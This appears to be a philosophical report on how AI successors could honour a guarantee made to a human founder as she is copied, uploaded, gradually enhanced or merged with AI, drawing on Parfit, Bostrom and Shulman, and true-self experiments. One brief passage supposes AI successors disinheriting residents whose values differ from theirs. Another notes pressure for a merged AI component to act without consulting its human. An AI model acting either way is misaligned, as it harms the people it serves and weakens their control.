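Philosophers who base identity on continuity usually add a clause that excludes branching. Under such a clause, the founder stops existing when somebody starts the second copy, even though nothing has happened to the first copy. Gustafsson's *Non-branching personal persistence* (2019) argues that earlier versions of the clause are inadequate and proposes a new one.

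David Lewis's solution was "multiple occupancy", in which two people shared the founder's body all along and separated only at the copying. A thousand copies would then mean that a thousand people had signed the guarantee, and nobody at the signing could have known the number. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects this account and instead distinguishes a type from its tokens, as when one word appears three times on a page. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies.

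Defenders of branching identity hold that a person's consciousness continues in every later mind that has at least half of her psychological structure at the moment of copying. They base this threshold on medical cases. Patients who lose one hemisphere of the brain remain conscious, and when surgeons cut the connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy, tests suggest that each hemisphere has its own stream of experience. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* extends the view to a patient who stays awake during a nondestructive scan, rejecting the common assumption that her stream of consciousness continues only in the original body. The view leads some defenders to recommend destructive scanning, because a surviving biological branch would still age and die.

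Critics answer that the theory of branching identity lacks justification and interprets branching no better than Parfit did. They seem right, at least for the purpose of counting claimants. Both Parfit and the theory's defenders accept that the copies go on to have separate experiences and become different selves. They still disagree about whether a stream of consciousness continues over and above the psychological links. That might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to enter the clinic, but the AI successors can't use it to work out how many people are asking for energy.

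Requiring more psychological continuity would not single out one copy as the original person. At the moment of copying, every copy is as continuous with the original as an ordinary person is from one second to the next, so either all of the copies or none would meet even the strictest requirement.

One might wonder whether copies that run in perfect step are really two people. Branches are usually counted as two people because they have contradictory properties at the same time, such as being awake and being asleep. Demarest argues in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)* that this explanation fails, and that the branches are two simply because one person branched into them. Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If he is right, an abuser who tortured two synchronised copies would cause twice as much pain as one who tortured a single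 copy. The duty not to torture is therefore owed to each copy, however the settlement divides votes and energy.

It also matters whether one copy survives in another. *Fission, sameness, and survival* raises the objection that, on Parfit's own specifications, relation R (psychological connectedness and continuity) holds between branches as well as along each one. If so, the AI successors could delete 999 of a thousand copies and claim that everyone had survived in the last one. In 1993, Parfit held that psychological continuity is transitive only when followed in one direction in time. On this view, the founder is continuous with each copy, but the copies are not continuous with each other, so a copy facing deletion would have good reason to object.

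### Ten uploads among a thousand neighbours

Suppose a village in the settlement has 1,000 unchanged humans and 10 uploads, each with an equal share of votes and energy. The uploads together hold about 1% of the shares. If each upload then runs as 1,000 copies, the village has 11,000 residents, 10,000 of them copies.

If the village counts each copy as a person, the uploads hold 10,000 of 11,000 shares, or about 91%, and control the village even though nobody has died, left or changed their mind. If it counts each set of copies as one person, each set divides one share, and the uploads together still hold about 1%.

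Suppose the AI successors supply 1,010,000 units of energy a year, or 1,000 for each resident before the copying. An unchanged human needs 500 units to live and a copy needs 10. Under the head count, everyone gets about 92 units, so the copies have about nine times what they need and the humans starve. Under the count by original, the humans keep their 1,000 units while each copy gets 1, a tenth of what it needs.

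Counting by original at least lets an upload plan, since if she knew the rule she could run 100 copies on her 1,000 units. If she ran 1,000 anyway, it sounds harsh to leave 900 of them without power for her mistake. A child should not starve because its parents were reckless, but a copy, unlike a child, remembers making the decision. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that closely related instances of an AI may share rights and responsibilities, as we hold a person responsible for what she did years ago.

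The same rule raises a question about fairness among the copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, many people think someone may accept a loss at one time for a greater gain at another, but that imposing losses on one person for another's benefit is wrong. Giving all the energy to the best hundred copies is like saving for retirement if the thousand copies are one person, but it sacrifices 900 people if each copy is a separate person.

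A third rule would say that nobody's copying may reduce what anyone else has. While the total stays fixed, this has the same result as counting by original. The two differ when the copies do useful work. Suppose their work raises the village's energy tenfold, to 10,100,000 units:

| Rule | Total stays at 1,010,000 | Total grows to 10,100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Count by head | Each human 92, each copy 92 | Each human 918, each copy 918 |
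| Count by original person | Each human 1,000, each copy 1 | Each human 10,000, each copy 10 |
| No dilution of others' amounts | Each human 1,000, each copy 1 | Each human 1,000, each copy 910 |

Counting by head leaves the humans worse off than before the copying, even though the village is ten times richer. Counting by original gives the humans nearly all of a gain that the copies produced. The no-dilution rule protects the humans and lets the copies live on what they add, but it assumes that the guarantee was for an amount of energy. If it was for a fraction of the total, the rule would give the same result as counting by original. The two also give the same result for votes, because total voting power is fixed.

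Counting by original becomes harder to defend as time passes. A copy that has spent fifty years with its own friends and work would still have a thousandth of a vote. A compromise is to weight each copy's vote by the fraction of its remembered life lived since the copying. If the ten uploads were seventy when they were copied, a copy's weight would be zero on the first day and one eighth after ten years. The copies together would outweigh the 1,000 humans after about eight years. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, that would take about three days, so the settlement would have to measure years by the calendar and not by experience.

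### Super-beneficiaries and the problem of equal treatment

The energy figures above are invented, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect a similar gap. They discuss digital minds in general, including AI systems and uploads. Reproduction by copying is the first of nine ways they list in which such minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do. They call a being with this superhuman efficiency a super-beneficiary. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

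Shulman and Bostrom think that several kinds of super-beneficiary will be feasible. A mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. Its designers might remove the boredom that limits human pleasures, or give it a desire that is very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for someone to press a certain red button once. They also imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which would be 120 times as much life.

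They then show how familiar principles of equality cause problems. If digital minds have an equal claim to a state's basic income and multiply quickly, the payment falls below what a human needs to live. If the state instead spends money wherever it does the most good, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human. Equal votes would give digital minds an enormous majority, and so control of welfare payments and property law. To avoid this, the state would have to favour humans over beings of at least equal moral status, or restrict copying in a way that would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

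Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could favour their own kind, as states favour their citizens over poorer foreigners. They warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppression, and ask whether the policy would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Some digital minds may be so unlike us that different treatment is fair, but Shulman and Bostrom say this does not apply to minds very similar to ours, such as whole brain emulations (uploads).

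Their test is whether we would accept a rule for humans with the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would probably limit births by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop the richest candidates from winning elections with "voting-clones", for instance by making the creator share one vote with the copies, which would count voters by original.

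This explains why the village could restrict copying without restricting ordinary families. Parents also dilute their neighbours' votes, but their children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and often disagree with them. Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds. They add that copies from illegal mass production might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin.

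One of the eleven objections in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* is that a large population of digital minds would produce a lot of welfare in total, but size alone doesn't make any of them more efficient than a human. This is correct. In the village, the copies get 91% of the shares because of their number, even if each enjoys life exactly as much as a human does, so copying is a separate problem from super-beneficiary status.

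Another objection is that equal treatment doesn't require equal shares. Many states pay disability benefits that other citizens don't receive, and few people call this unfair. Likewise, the village could give each human 500 units and each copy 10, using 600,000 of its 1,010,000 units. But the uploads could keep copying themselves. Once each ran about 5,100 copies, basic needs would use up the whole supply, and the next copy would take energy that someone needed to live. Distributing energy by need postpones the problem, but the village would still need a rule about copying.

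Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They think this could be 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. The forum post points out that they never explain why so small a share would be nearly as good. The reason is probably that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. The claim also depends on a great deal of growth, since the village's energy supply would have to grow about 9,900 times for 0.01% of it to give the 1,000 humans their original 1,000 units each.

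Some people doubt that the vote needs protecting. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among uploads, one participant says that having no power over Google doesn't inconvenience him. But he can stop using Google, whereas the villagers depend on whoever controls the energy. They could give up equal votes more safely if nobody could vote to cut off their supply.

### An economy of copied workers

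Copies can also harm their neighbours through the market, without touching anyone's share. Sotala (2012) reports in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that the economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy whichever mind will do a job for the lowest wage until demand for that type of worker is met. A human worker takes two or three decades to raise, and an American child costs more than $200,000 over 18 years. An employer would pay only for the hardware to run a copy, so wages would fall to about that price.

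Hanson pictures billions of digital minds living in the volume of a present-day skyscraper and paying "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". Each copy would be poor, but the copies as a group would control great wealth if they could cooperate. Their lives might also be short. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners would often delete a mind to run a newer one that earned more on the same hardware.

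In such an economy, a villager who lived on wages could starve even if the no-dilution rule protected every share. A guaranteed fixed sum of money would help her little if energy and land prices kept rising. Only a guarantee of the energy and land themselves, like the settlement's, would protect her.

### Copies of an AI successor

If the ten copied minds were AI systems instead of uploads, each with one share and 1,000 copies, the head count would again give them about 91%, and their copies would push down wages in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we might require any arrangement to follow a principle such as ontogeny non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Anyone who accepts this principle would need a reason other than a difference in moral status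 to let an upload multiply her share while forbidding an otherwise identical AI system to do so.

Human origin could still affect who has a share to begin with. The founder had one before she was uploaded, whereas an AI system that its makers started as a thousand copies never had a share to divide. The village would first have to decide whether to give it one share, a thousand or none. But once both minds have a share, copying either of them raises the same question of fairness.

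Some readers think the problem goes beyond fair shares. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list as "too conservative, too anthropomorphic", because it adapts something like a declaration of human rights to beings who may not fit its categories. "One person, one vote" does assume that people are separate individuals who can't be produced overnight, and uploads break that assumption as thoroughly as AI systems do.

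If the inspector visited the village after a head count, she would find that the AI successors had delivered all the energy they promised and that no AI system had taken any. All of it would have gone to residents of human origin, and the 1,000 unchanged humans would be starving on 92 units each.

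## One person enhanced step by step for centuries

Suppose the founder avoids the scanner, so nobody can copy her, and improves herself a little at a time. She signs the guarantee at thirty. Over the following decades she has her ageing stopped, then improves her memory, then adds a device that speeds up her thinking, and she gives herself a few years to get used to each change. The artificial parts enter her brain slowly enough to satisfy both Chalmers and Weber. After four hundred years she is one of the residents whom the inspector cannot tell from an AI successor, and she still says that the AI successors made their promise to her. Only one person has ever claimed to be the founder, and there is no day on which she obviously died. The remaining doubt is whether anyone can change this much and keep a claim they had at thirty.

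### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that scientists recorded the state of every cell in the film star Greta Garbo when she was thirty. They then operate on him, replacing some of his cells with cells like hers. He calls the range of possible operations the Combined Spectrum. In the mildest, the person who wakes up has lost a few of Parfit's memories, seems to remember a little of Garbo's life, enjoys acting and has eyes slightly more like hers. Further along, the patient is more like Garbo and less like Parfit. In the last operation, the scientists destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

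Parfit had already considered changing his mind and his body separately. If a surgeon altered his memories and character until he resembled Napoleon, someone could say that he survived because his brain was still alive. If scientists replaced his cells with exact duplicates, someone could say that he survived because his mind was preserved. In the Combined Spectrum, both physical and psychological continuity are gone by the far end, so nobody can plausibly say that the replica of Garbo is Parfit.

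That leaves two possibilities. One is that a sharp border lies somewhere in the range, so that Parfit would wake up in one case but be dead in the next, where a few more cells and one more trait are changed. He finds this hard to believe because the two cases differ so little. Nor could any experiment locate the border, since the patient's own opinion about who he is would prove nothing. A believer in souls might expect a border, but then replacing cells should at some point wipe out all of a patient's memories and traits at once, when the soul departed. Parfit sees no evidence of that, and much evidence that the brain carries our mental life.

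Parfit accepts the other possibility, that in the middle cases the question "Is this person me?" has no answer. He compares these cases to a club that stops meeting and whose members start meeting again years later under the same name and rules. If no rule covers the gap, we can know everything that happened and still be unable to say whether it is the old club or a new one. Parfit calls such a question empty.

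People could still draw an arbitrary line, just as they could decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine do not. Parfit allows this, but he says that such a line cannot justify treating the case on one side as ordinary survival and the case next to it as death. The AI successors should consider this before they write a percentage into the guarantee.

### A spectrum that ends with an AI successor

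Our variation on Parfit's example replaces Garbo with an AI successor. At the near end of the range, the founder goes home unchanged. In the middle, half of her memories, aims and abilities are her own and half are like those of the AI successor. At the far end, the resulting mind is no different from an AI successor and remembers nothing of the founder's life. If Parfit is right about Garbo, there is no sharp border here either, and the patient in the middle is neither clearly the founder nor clearly someone else. It would be just as hard to say whether she was human.

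Parfit's cases are alternatives, and in each the scientists operate once on the same man. The founder instead passes through the stages in order and lives for years at each. This makes a large difference on Parfit's account of psychological continuity. When scientists turn a patient into an AI successor in one operation, nothing psychological connects the patient to the mind that wakes up. The founder may end with exactly the same kind of mind, having forgotten even the signing, but she is psychologically continuous with the woman who signed because at every stage she remembered the stage before.

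So the AI successors cannot decide whether someone holds the founder's claim just from what she is like now. They might require an unbroken chain of psychological links, a minimum number of direct links to the woman who signed, the same core values, or her own consent to every step. Any of these standards can be so loose that any mind could hold the claim, or so strict that an ordinary old woman would lose the claims she had as a child.

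### An unbroken chain

Suppose 90% of the founder's direct psychological links to her thirty-year-old self survive each decade. After 70 years about 48% of them remain (0.9⁷), and after 300 years about 4%. Yet she is always strongly linked to the person she was a decade earlier, so the chain never breaks. The last column shows what happens if an improved memory raises the survival rate to 99% per decade.

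| Years since signing | Links left if 90% survive each decade | Links left if 99% survive each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 70 | 48% | 93% |
| 200 | 12% | 82% |
| 300 | 4% | 74% |
| 400 | 1% | 67% |

This example simplifies Parfit's definition of strong connectedness, which requires at least half the usual number of links over each day. Unlike Parfit, it assumes a fixed stock of links that shrinks at a constant rate, and it ignores the new links the founder forms along the way. It also gives forgetting a breakfast the same weight as abandoning an ideal.

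Losing 10% of her links in a decade means the founder loses about three in 100,000 each day, so she would easily pass Parfit's daily test. On the same simplified picture, someone who kept only half of her links each day would also pass, though she would have fewer than one in a thousand left after ten days. A chain of days that each pass the test can therefore end in any kind of mind, including one no different from an AI successor.

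Under this requirement, a woman of ninety keeps her property even if she recalls little of her childhood, because a chain of psychological connections still links her to it. But the requirement is too strict for some stroke patients. A severe stroke might destroy most of a patient's memories and much of her character in one night. Parfit thinks a person can survive complete amnesia if enough of her other traits continue, but the stroke may not leave enough of those either. Everyone would still treat her as the owner of her house, and nobody would give it to her heirs while she was alive.

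### A minimum of direct connection

Parfit thinks that connectedness matters more than continuity, both in theory and in practice, so the AI successors might count only direct links to the woman who signed. If they required half of those links to remain, she would lose her claim about 66 years after signing. By the same rule, a woman of 75 could no longer claim what someone promised her when she was eight. If they required only a tenth, the woman who signed would keep her claim for about 218 years, but a person's links to her infancy may fall below a tenth long before she is old.

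The rule would also favour people who had enhanced their memories. A resident who stopped ageing but changed nothing else might keep 4% of her links after 300 years, while a neighbour with an artificial memory might keep 74%. It would be strange if an artificial memory made it easier to keep a claim made on behalf of humans.

The ethicist Walter Glannon relied on direct connection when he argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because no one could remain the same person for so long. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting centuries, that the old often remember early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove much of the difficulty. He adds that Glannon's argument would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults do not remember being toddlers and toddlers make no plans for middle age.

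The AI successors could let the founder's claim fade along with her psychological links instead of setting a cut-off. *Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders* takes up Parfit's idea that the extent of a person's psychological connectedness explains why she is responsible for her past acts and should care about her own future. But if the founder's share of the settlement's land shrank to 4% of its original size after three centuries, she would have less than a newborn, who has a full share and no psychological links to any founder. A fading claim makes sense only for something that the AI successors promised to the founder alone. Even then, they could renew the promise every fifty years, when she would still have about 59% of her links to herself at the previous signing.

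### Whether the change could be good for her

Both the minimum and the fading claim treat the loss of links as a loss for the founder. Bostrom thinks it need not be, although he accepts that changing into someone with a better life is not always good for a person. He supposes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, and that Bloggs agrees. Turning into Haydn still might not be good for Bloggs, because he would lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and might not be there to enjoy the result. Someone becoming posthuman could keep all of these and add to them.

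Bostrom describes how this might go. At first you concentrate better, understand arguments that used to defeat you and enjoy music more. By your 170th birthday you speak a language that has grown out of English and share thoughts that no unenhanced human could have. He thinks that the case for your still being you is strongest if seven conditions hold:

- The changes add to your old abilities without sacrificing any.
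- They happen gradually.
- You choose each step freely and competently.
- You can still use your old abilities from time to time.
- You keep your memories and many of your basic desires.
- You keep many of your old relationships.
- The transformation fits the story you tell about your own life.

He doesn't require all seven, and he says we should not judge technological change more strictly than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. But a founder who had reached the far end of the spectrum would have lost her memories, her basic desires and probably her friends. Her case would be closer to Bloggs turning into Haydn than to Bostrom's 170-year-old. His argument supports a good deal of enhancement, but it doesn't show that she would gain from going that far.

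Agar would stop her much sooner. His *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford quotes, describes enhancement as something "it's possible to have too much of". He accepts moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement cuts people off from what they value.

Suppose the founder loves teaching the village children chess. After several enhancements, she sees at a glance how every game will end. She still remembers the children and is free to teach them, but she can no longer care about it as she did. Something similar happens in Bostrom's own story, where an early effect of enhancement is that you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends and find new friends with whom you can discuss more significant things. Bostrom presents this as an improvement. Agar could see it as the beginning of the loss, and so might the old friends.

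Asking the founder afterwards would not settle the dispute. Blackford points out that radical enhancement changes the values by which a person later judges it, so she might be delighted with the result because the procedure had given her values that favor it. He finds it plausible that we can choose only by our present values. These usually include some openness to change, so people can sensibly marry or emigrate, but he doubts that this openness easily extends to something as unprecedented as radical enhancement. He therefore sees some reason for even people who like the idea to proceed in small steps.

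Bostrom replies mainly by comparing enhancement to growing up. An adult has vastly greater abilities than she had as an infant, though she has lost a few, such as learning a language without an accent, and her desires are quite different. If she is still the same person, a posthuman could also be the same person as the human she once was. If she isn't, losing one's identity in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks losing psychological links is bad in itself.

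The comparison is weaker as an answer to Agar. Billions of adults can tell children what adulthood is like, but nobody can yet describe radical enhancement from experience. Growing up also levels off, while the founder's development has no planned end. Finally, philosophers who think we are organisms have no doubt that a child survives growing up, because she remains one living organism throughout, but they would doubt that a founder survives the replacement of her whole brain and body.

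A seven-year-old might dread becoming someone who finds toy trains boring, and adults rightly don't treat this as a reason to stop her from growing up. Agar needs to explain why the founder's dread of losing interest in the village children should count for more. He could say that the founder has thought about what she cares for and built a life around it, which the child hasn't had the chance to do. If that is right, which links the founder loses matters more than how many.

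### Which changes people think end a person

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people agree. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reported five experiments with American participants. In the first, 148 people each read one version of a story about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. They then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when Jim came out unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, participants only leaned towards saying that a Jim without a conscience was no longer Jim.

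In another experiment, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. The average rating was 61% for moral traits and 39% for memories. Some results suggest relationships matter more than the size of the mental loss. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, but losing the ability to recognise celebrities, a defect of the same kind, scored 19%. The pattern also held when participants imagined a soul moving to a new body or a person being reincarnated.

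In the experiment closest to the founder's case, 79 participants imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, at the age of 25, and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his "true self".

| Kind of change | Average rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | 62% | Cruel 71%, honest 61% |
| Personality | 45% | Adventurous 50%, shy 48% |
| Basic cognition | 38% | Better at planning ahead 39%, better at multitasking 32% |
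| Memory | 36% | Remembers experiences more vividly 38%, forgetful 47% |
| Preferences | 31% | Likes classical music 36% |
| Perception | 30% | Sharper night vision 19% |

The participants gave low scores to the improvements that resemble the founder's early enhancements, so they would probably have recognised her after the first few. But they were rating the kinds of changes that happen to ageing friends, and their ratings may not apply to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster.

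Later work supports the main result with some qualifications. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, repeated the research and compared morality with ideology and religion. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists their attempt as successful in its entry *The essential moral self*. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that becoming a better or a worse person disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. The effect was weaker or absent in people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy. In the experiments of *The Aesthetic Self*, changes in taste in music and art affected perceived identity in a similar way to moral changes. Each participant considered a single change and first said how important that area of life was to them. This difference in method may explain why earlier studies ranked taste much lower.

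Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raised a more basic objection in 2018, that this research confuses being the same person with being similar. Someone who says that a friend is "not the same person" after prison usually means that he has changed, and would still expect him to repay a loan. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) took up the objection in *The moral self and moral duties* by also giving participants a moral dilemma about the patients in a body-switch story, to see whom they felt they had duties towards. The question of duties is closer to the problem of AI successors. The ratings of Jim and the old friend reveal a good deal about what people value in one another, but they don't establish that a friend who has become cruel loses what others owe him.

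### The same core values

If the AI successors followed the participants' ratings, they would ask whether the founder still cared about what mattered most to her at thirty. This standard fits Agar's worry, and she could become far more intelligent and still meet it as long as she kept her kindness and loyalty to her children.

A standard that requires people to keep the same values excludes too many ordinary people. Parfit's young Russian lost his ideals by middle age. His wife might reasonably keep the promise she had made to his younger self, but nobody would say that people who had borrowed money from him in his youth no longer had to repay him. A bigot who gave up his prejudices at sixty would also fail the standard. On its own, the standard is also too generous, because many people share values such as honesty and kindness. An AI successor that had always shared the founder's values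 would meet it without ever having been her.

People are also poor judges of whether someone's values have survived. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) asked about 800 participants how far various changes in a person reflected that person's true self. Good changes received an average rating of 6.81, neutral ones 5.74 and bad ones 5.23. The study repeated one from 2014. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* reports a smaller but still substantial effect on one of the two measures, about half the original size. If AI successors judged as these participants did, they would conclude that the founder had kept her "real" values whenever she had moved towards theirs, and would be most likely to disinherit the residents who disagreed with them.

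### Her own consent to each step

The last standard is whether the founder agreed to each change when she made it. It resembles Bostrom's condition that the person choose every step freely and competently, and it doesn't require the AI successors to judge what she has become.

A strict consent standard would cut everyone off from early childhood, because no infant chooses to grow up. It would also cut people changed by illness or grief off from their earlier selves. The AI successors could avoid this by asking only that nobody had changed the founder against her will. But that standard, like the chain, allows any end point. After 300 years, the woman who approves the next step has about 4% of the thirty-year-old's links. The founder at thirty might have been horrified by the whole series of changes, but nobody asked her about more than the first step. She could have left instructions forbidding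 certain changes, as the young Russian did with his land, but they would still bind her at three hundred, when she knew much more.

Consent also does little to persuade people that someone is still the same person. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants judged a man called Jim who had become a better or worse person and either endorsed the change or didn't. They thought his identity had changed a great deal either way. Their ratings of how far it had changed averaged 75.8 when he endorsed the change and 79.7 when he didn't, a difference that accounted for about 1% of the variation.

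This is less damaging than it sounds, because consent and identity are separate questions. If someone forced an enhancement on the founder, she would still survive it. Her consent matters to whether anyone has wronged her, and so to whether the AI successors have kept their promise of non-interference.

The unbroken chain is the most defensible of these standards for deciding whether she still holds the claim, provided that the claim belongs to her as a person. Such a chain can connect her to a being of any kind, but the AI successors promised her the freedom to develop, and it would be odd if she lost the claim by using that freedom. Someone could reply that they made the promise to a human and that she has left the group it was meant for, as a person who emigrates may lose a citizen's benefits. That would be fair if the guarantee had included this condition and she had known when she would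 stop qualifying. The guarantee includes no such condition, and Parfit's argument suggests that any cutoff they added would be arbitrary.

The stroke patient's case shows that the AI successors should not demand an unbroken chain from everyone. They could accept either an unbroken chain or the same living human body. Parfit considers a similar view of identity and finds it coherent but open to grave objections, because both kinds of continuity can partly fail. In such cases, there may be no answer to whether the resident is the founder, and the AI successors would do better to honour the claim than to end it because of an arbitrary number.

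If the claim belongs to the species, psychological continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it. The founder would have left the species at some stage of her enhancement, however psychologically continuous she remained, while a patient with total amnesia would still belong to it. Psychological continuity also doesn't matter when change happens across generations, since nobody expects a woman to remember her great-grandmother's life.

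To decide the founder's case, the inspector would need the clinic's records more than an interview. She would look for a break in the chain, such as an upgrade that erased most of the founder's mind overnight, and for any step that someone forced on the founder. After such a break, with none of the original body left, the woman in the settlement would be a newcomer, with whatever claim newcomers have. If the records showed only a forced step, she would still be the founder but would have grounds for complaint.

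## People joined to AI systems

Every mind in the founder's story so far has come from her own. She could also join her mind to an AI system that somebody else built. Some of the best-known people in the technology industry recommend this for humans in general, so that humanity merges with AI instead of being succeeded by it.

### The case for merging

Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, argues for merging people with AI in *The Merge*, a short piece from 2017. He reasons that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. Humans could act as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one, and then fade into a side branch of evolution. Or they could work out how to merge with it, which he thinks is probably the best case. He uses "merge" loosely, to include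 both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Its first funding round raised about $250 million, according to reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

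Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, summarise his reasoning as a warning that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. When he presented Neuralink's device in 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection would let them choose to go along with it.

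Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. He expects tiny robots to link the brain to computers outside the body during the 2030s. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to put particles into the brain through the nose. Kurzweil thinks phones and other external devices slow our access to AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

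Altman's argument about conflict works only if nearly everyone merges. If only half of humanity merged, the merged and the unmerged would have very different powers and the same reason to fight. Merged people could also fight one another, as people do now. Altman wants "one team" whose members care about everyone's well-being, but connecting people to an AI system doesn't make them care about one another.

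Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good would itself be the disappearance of humanity. Whether that is true depends on how people merge with AI. An implant doesn't change a person's genes, so someone who has one still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and so do their children. The complaint is fairer against a merger that eventually discards the biological part.

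### What brain-computer interfaces can do

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and translates it into commands for a machine. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay. A surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking.

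Neuralink had 21 participants at the end of January 2026 and trials open in four countries, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). In November the company reported more than 30 participants and said the US Food and Drug Administration had let it begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) notes that the company gave neither the trial's size nor its length, and that permission to run it is not approval of the implant.

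Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Neuralink says that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. In October it claimed a record of 11.32 for a participant. According to a Kannada-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), nobody has independently checked the comparison with able-bodied users. One participant in Neuralink's speech trial produced 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an academic team's typing system, tested on two people, one of whom reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

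These are large gains for people who cannot move or speak, but Musk expected far more. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes him predicting that Neuralink would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". The new record is about three times the 3.7 bits per second that a volunteer in a Stanford study reached in 2017.

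The speed of human thought may explain why progress slows at about this level. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second in total, while the senses take in about a billion. If they are right, a person's own thinking limits how fast she can direct a computer, and Kurzweil is wrong to blame the phone. A better implant might pick up far more signals from the brain without helping anyone think faster.

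Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses the hope that an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" will help humans keep their collective grasp on the world. But an AI system that had to consult a human at 10 bits per second would spend most of its time waiting, which would put it at a disadvantage against a competitor without a human part. The merged person would therefore be under constant pressure to let her AI part act without consulting her.

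Information also travels mostly one way. Neuralink's current implants read signals from the brain, and users get the results through their eyes and ears. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a future study of restoring sight, which would require sending signals into the brain. Subsense is experimenting on mice.

The closest thing to a merger in 2026 is a prototype that Neuralink's engineers tested over three days at the home of a man who has lost his movement and speech to ALS. According to the Russian report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), he thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the AI agent Grok takes over his computer and carries out the task. Apart from the implant, this is much like giving an assistant a spoken instruction.

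### When a device is part of a mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended-mind thesis, which holds that part of a person's mind can lie outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook he carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers think that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if we say Inga knew the address before she recalled it, we should say Otto knew it before he opened the notebook.

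It doesn't make every useful object part of its user. Erler and Müller list the conditions that Clark later gave:

- The person can rely on having the device and typically uses it.
- She more or less automatically accepts what it tells her.
- She can easily get the information when she needs it.

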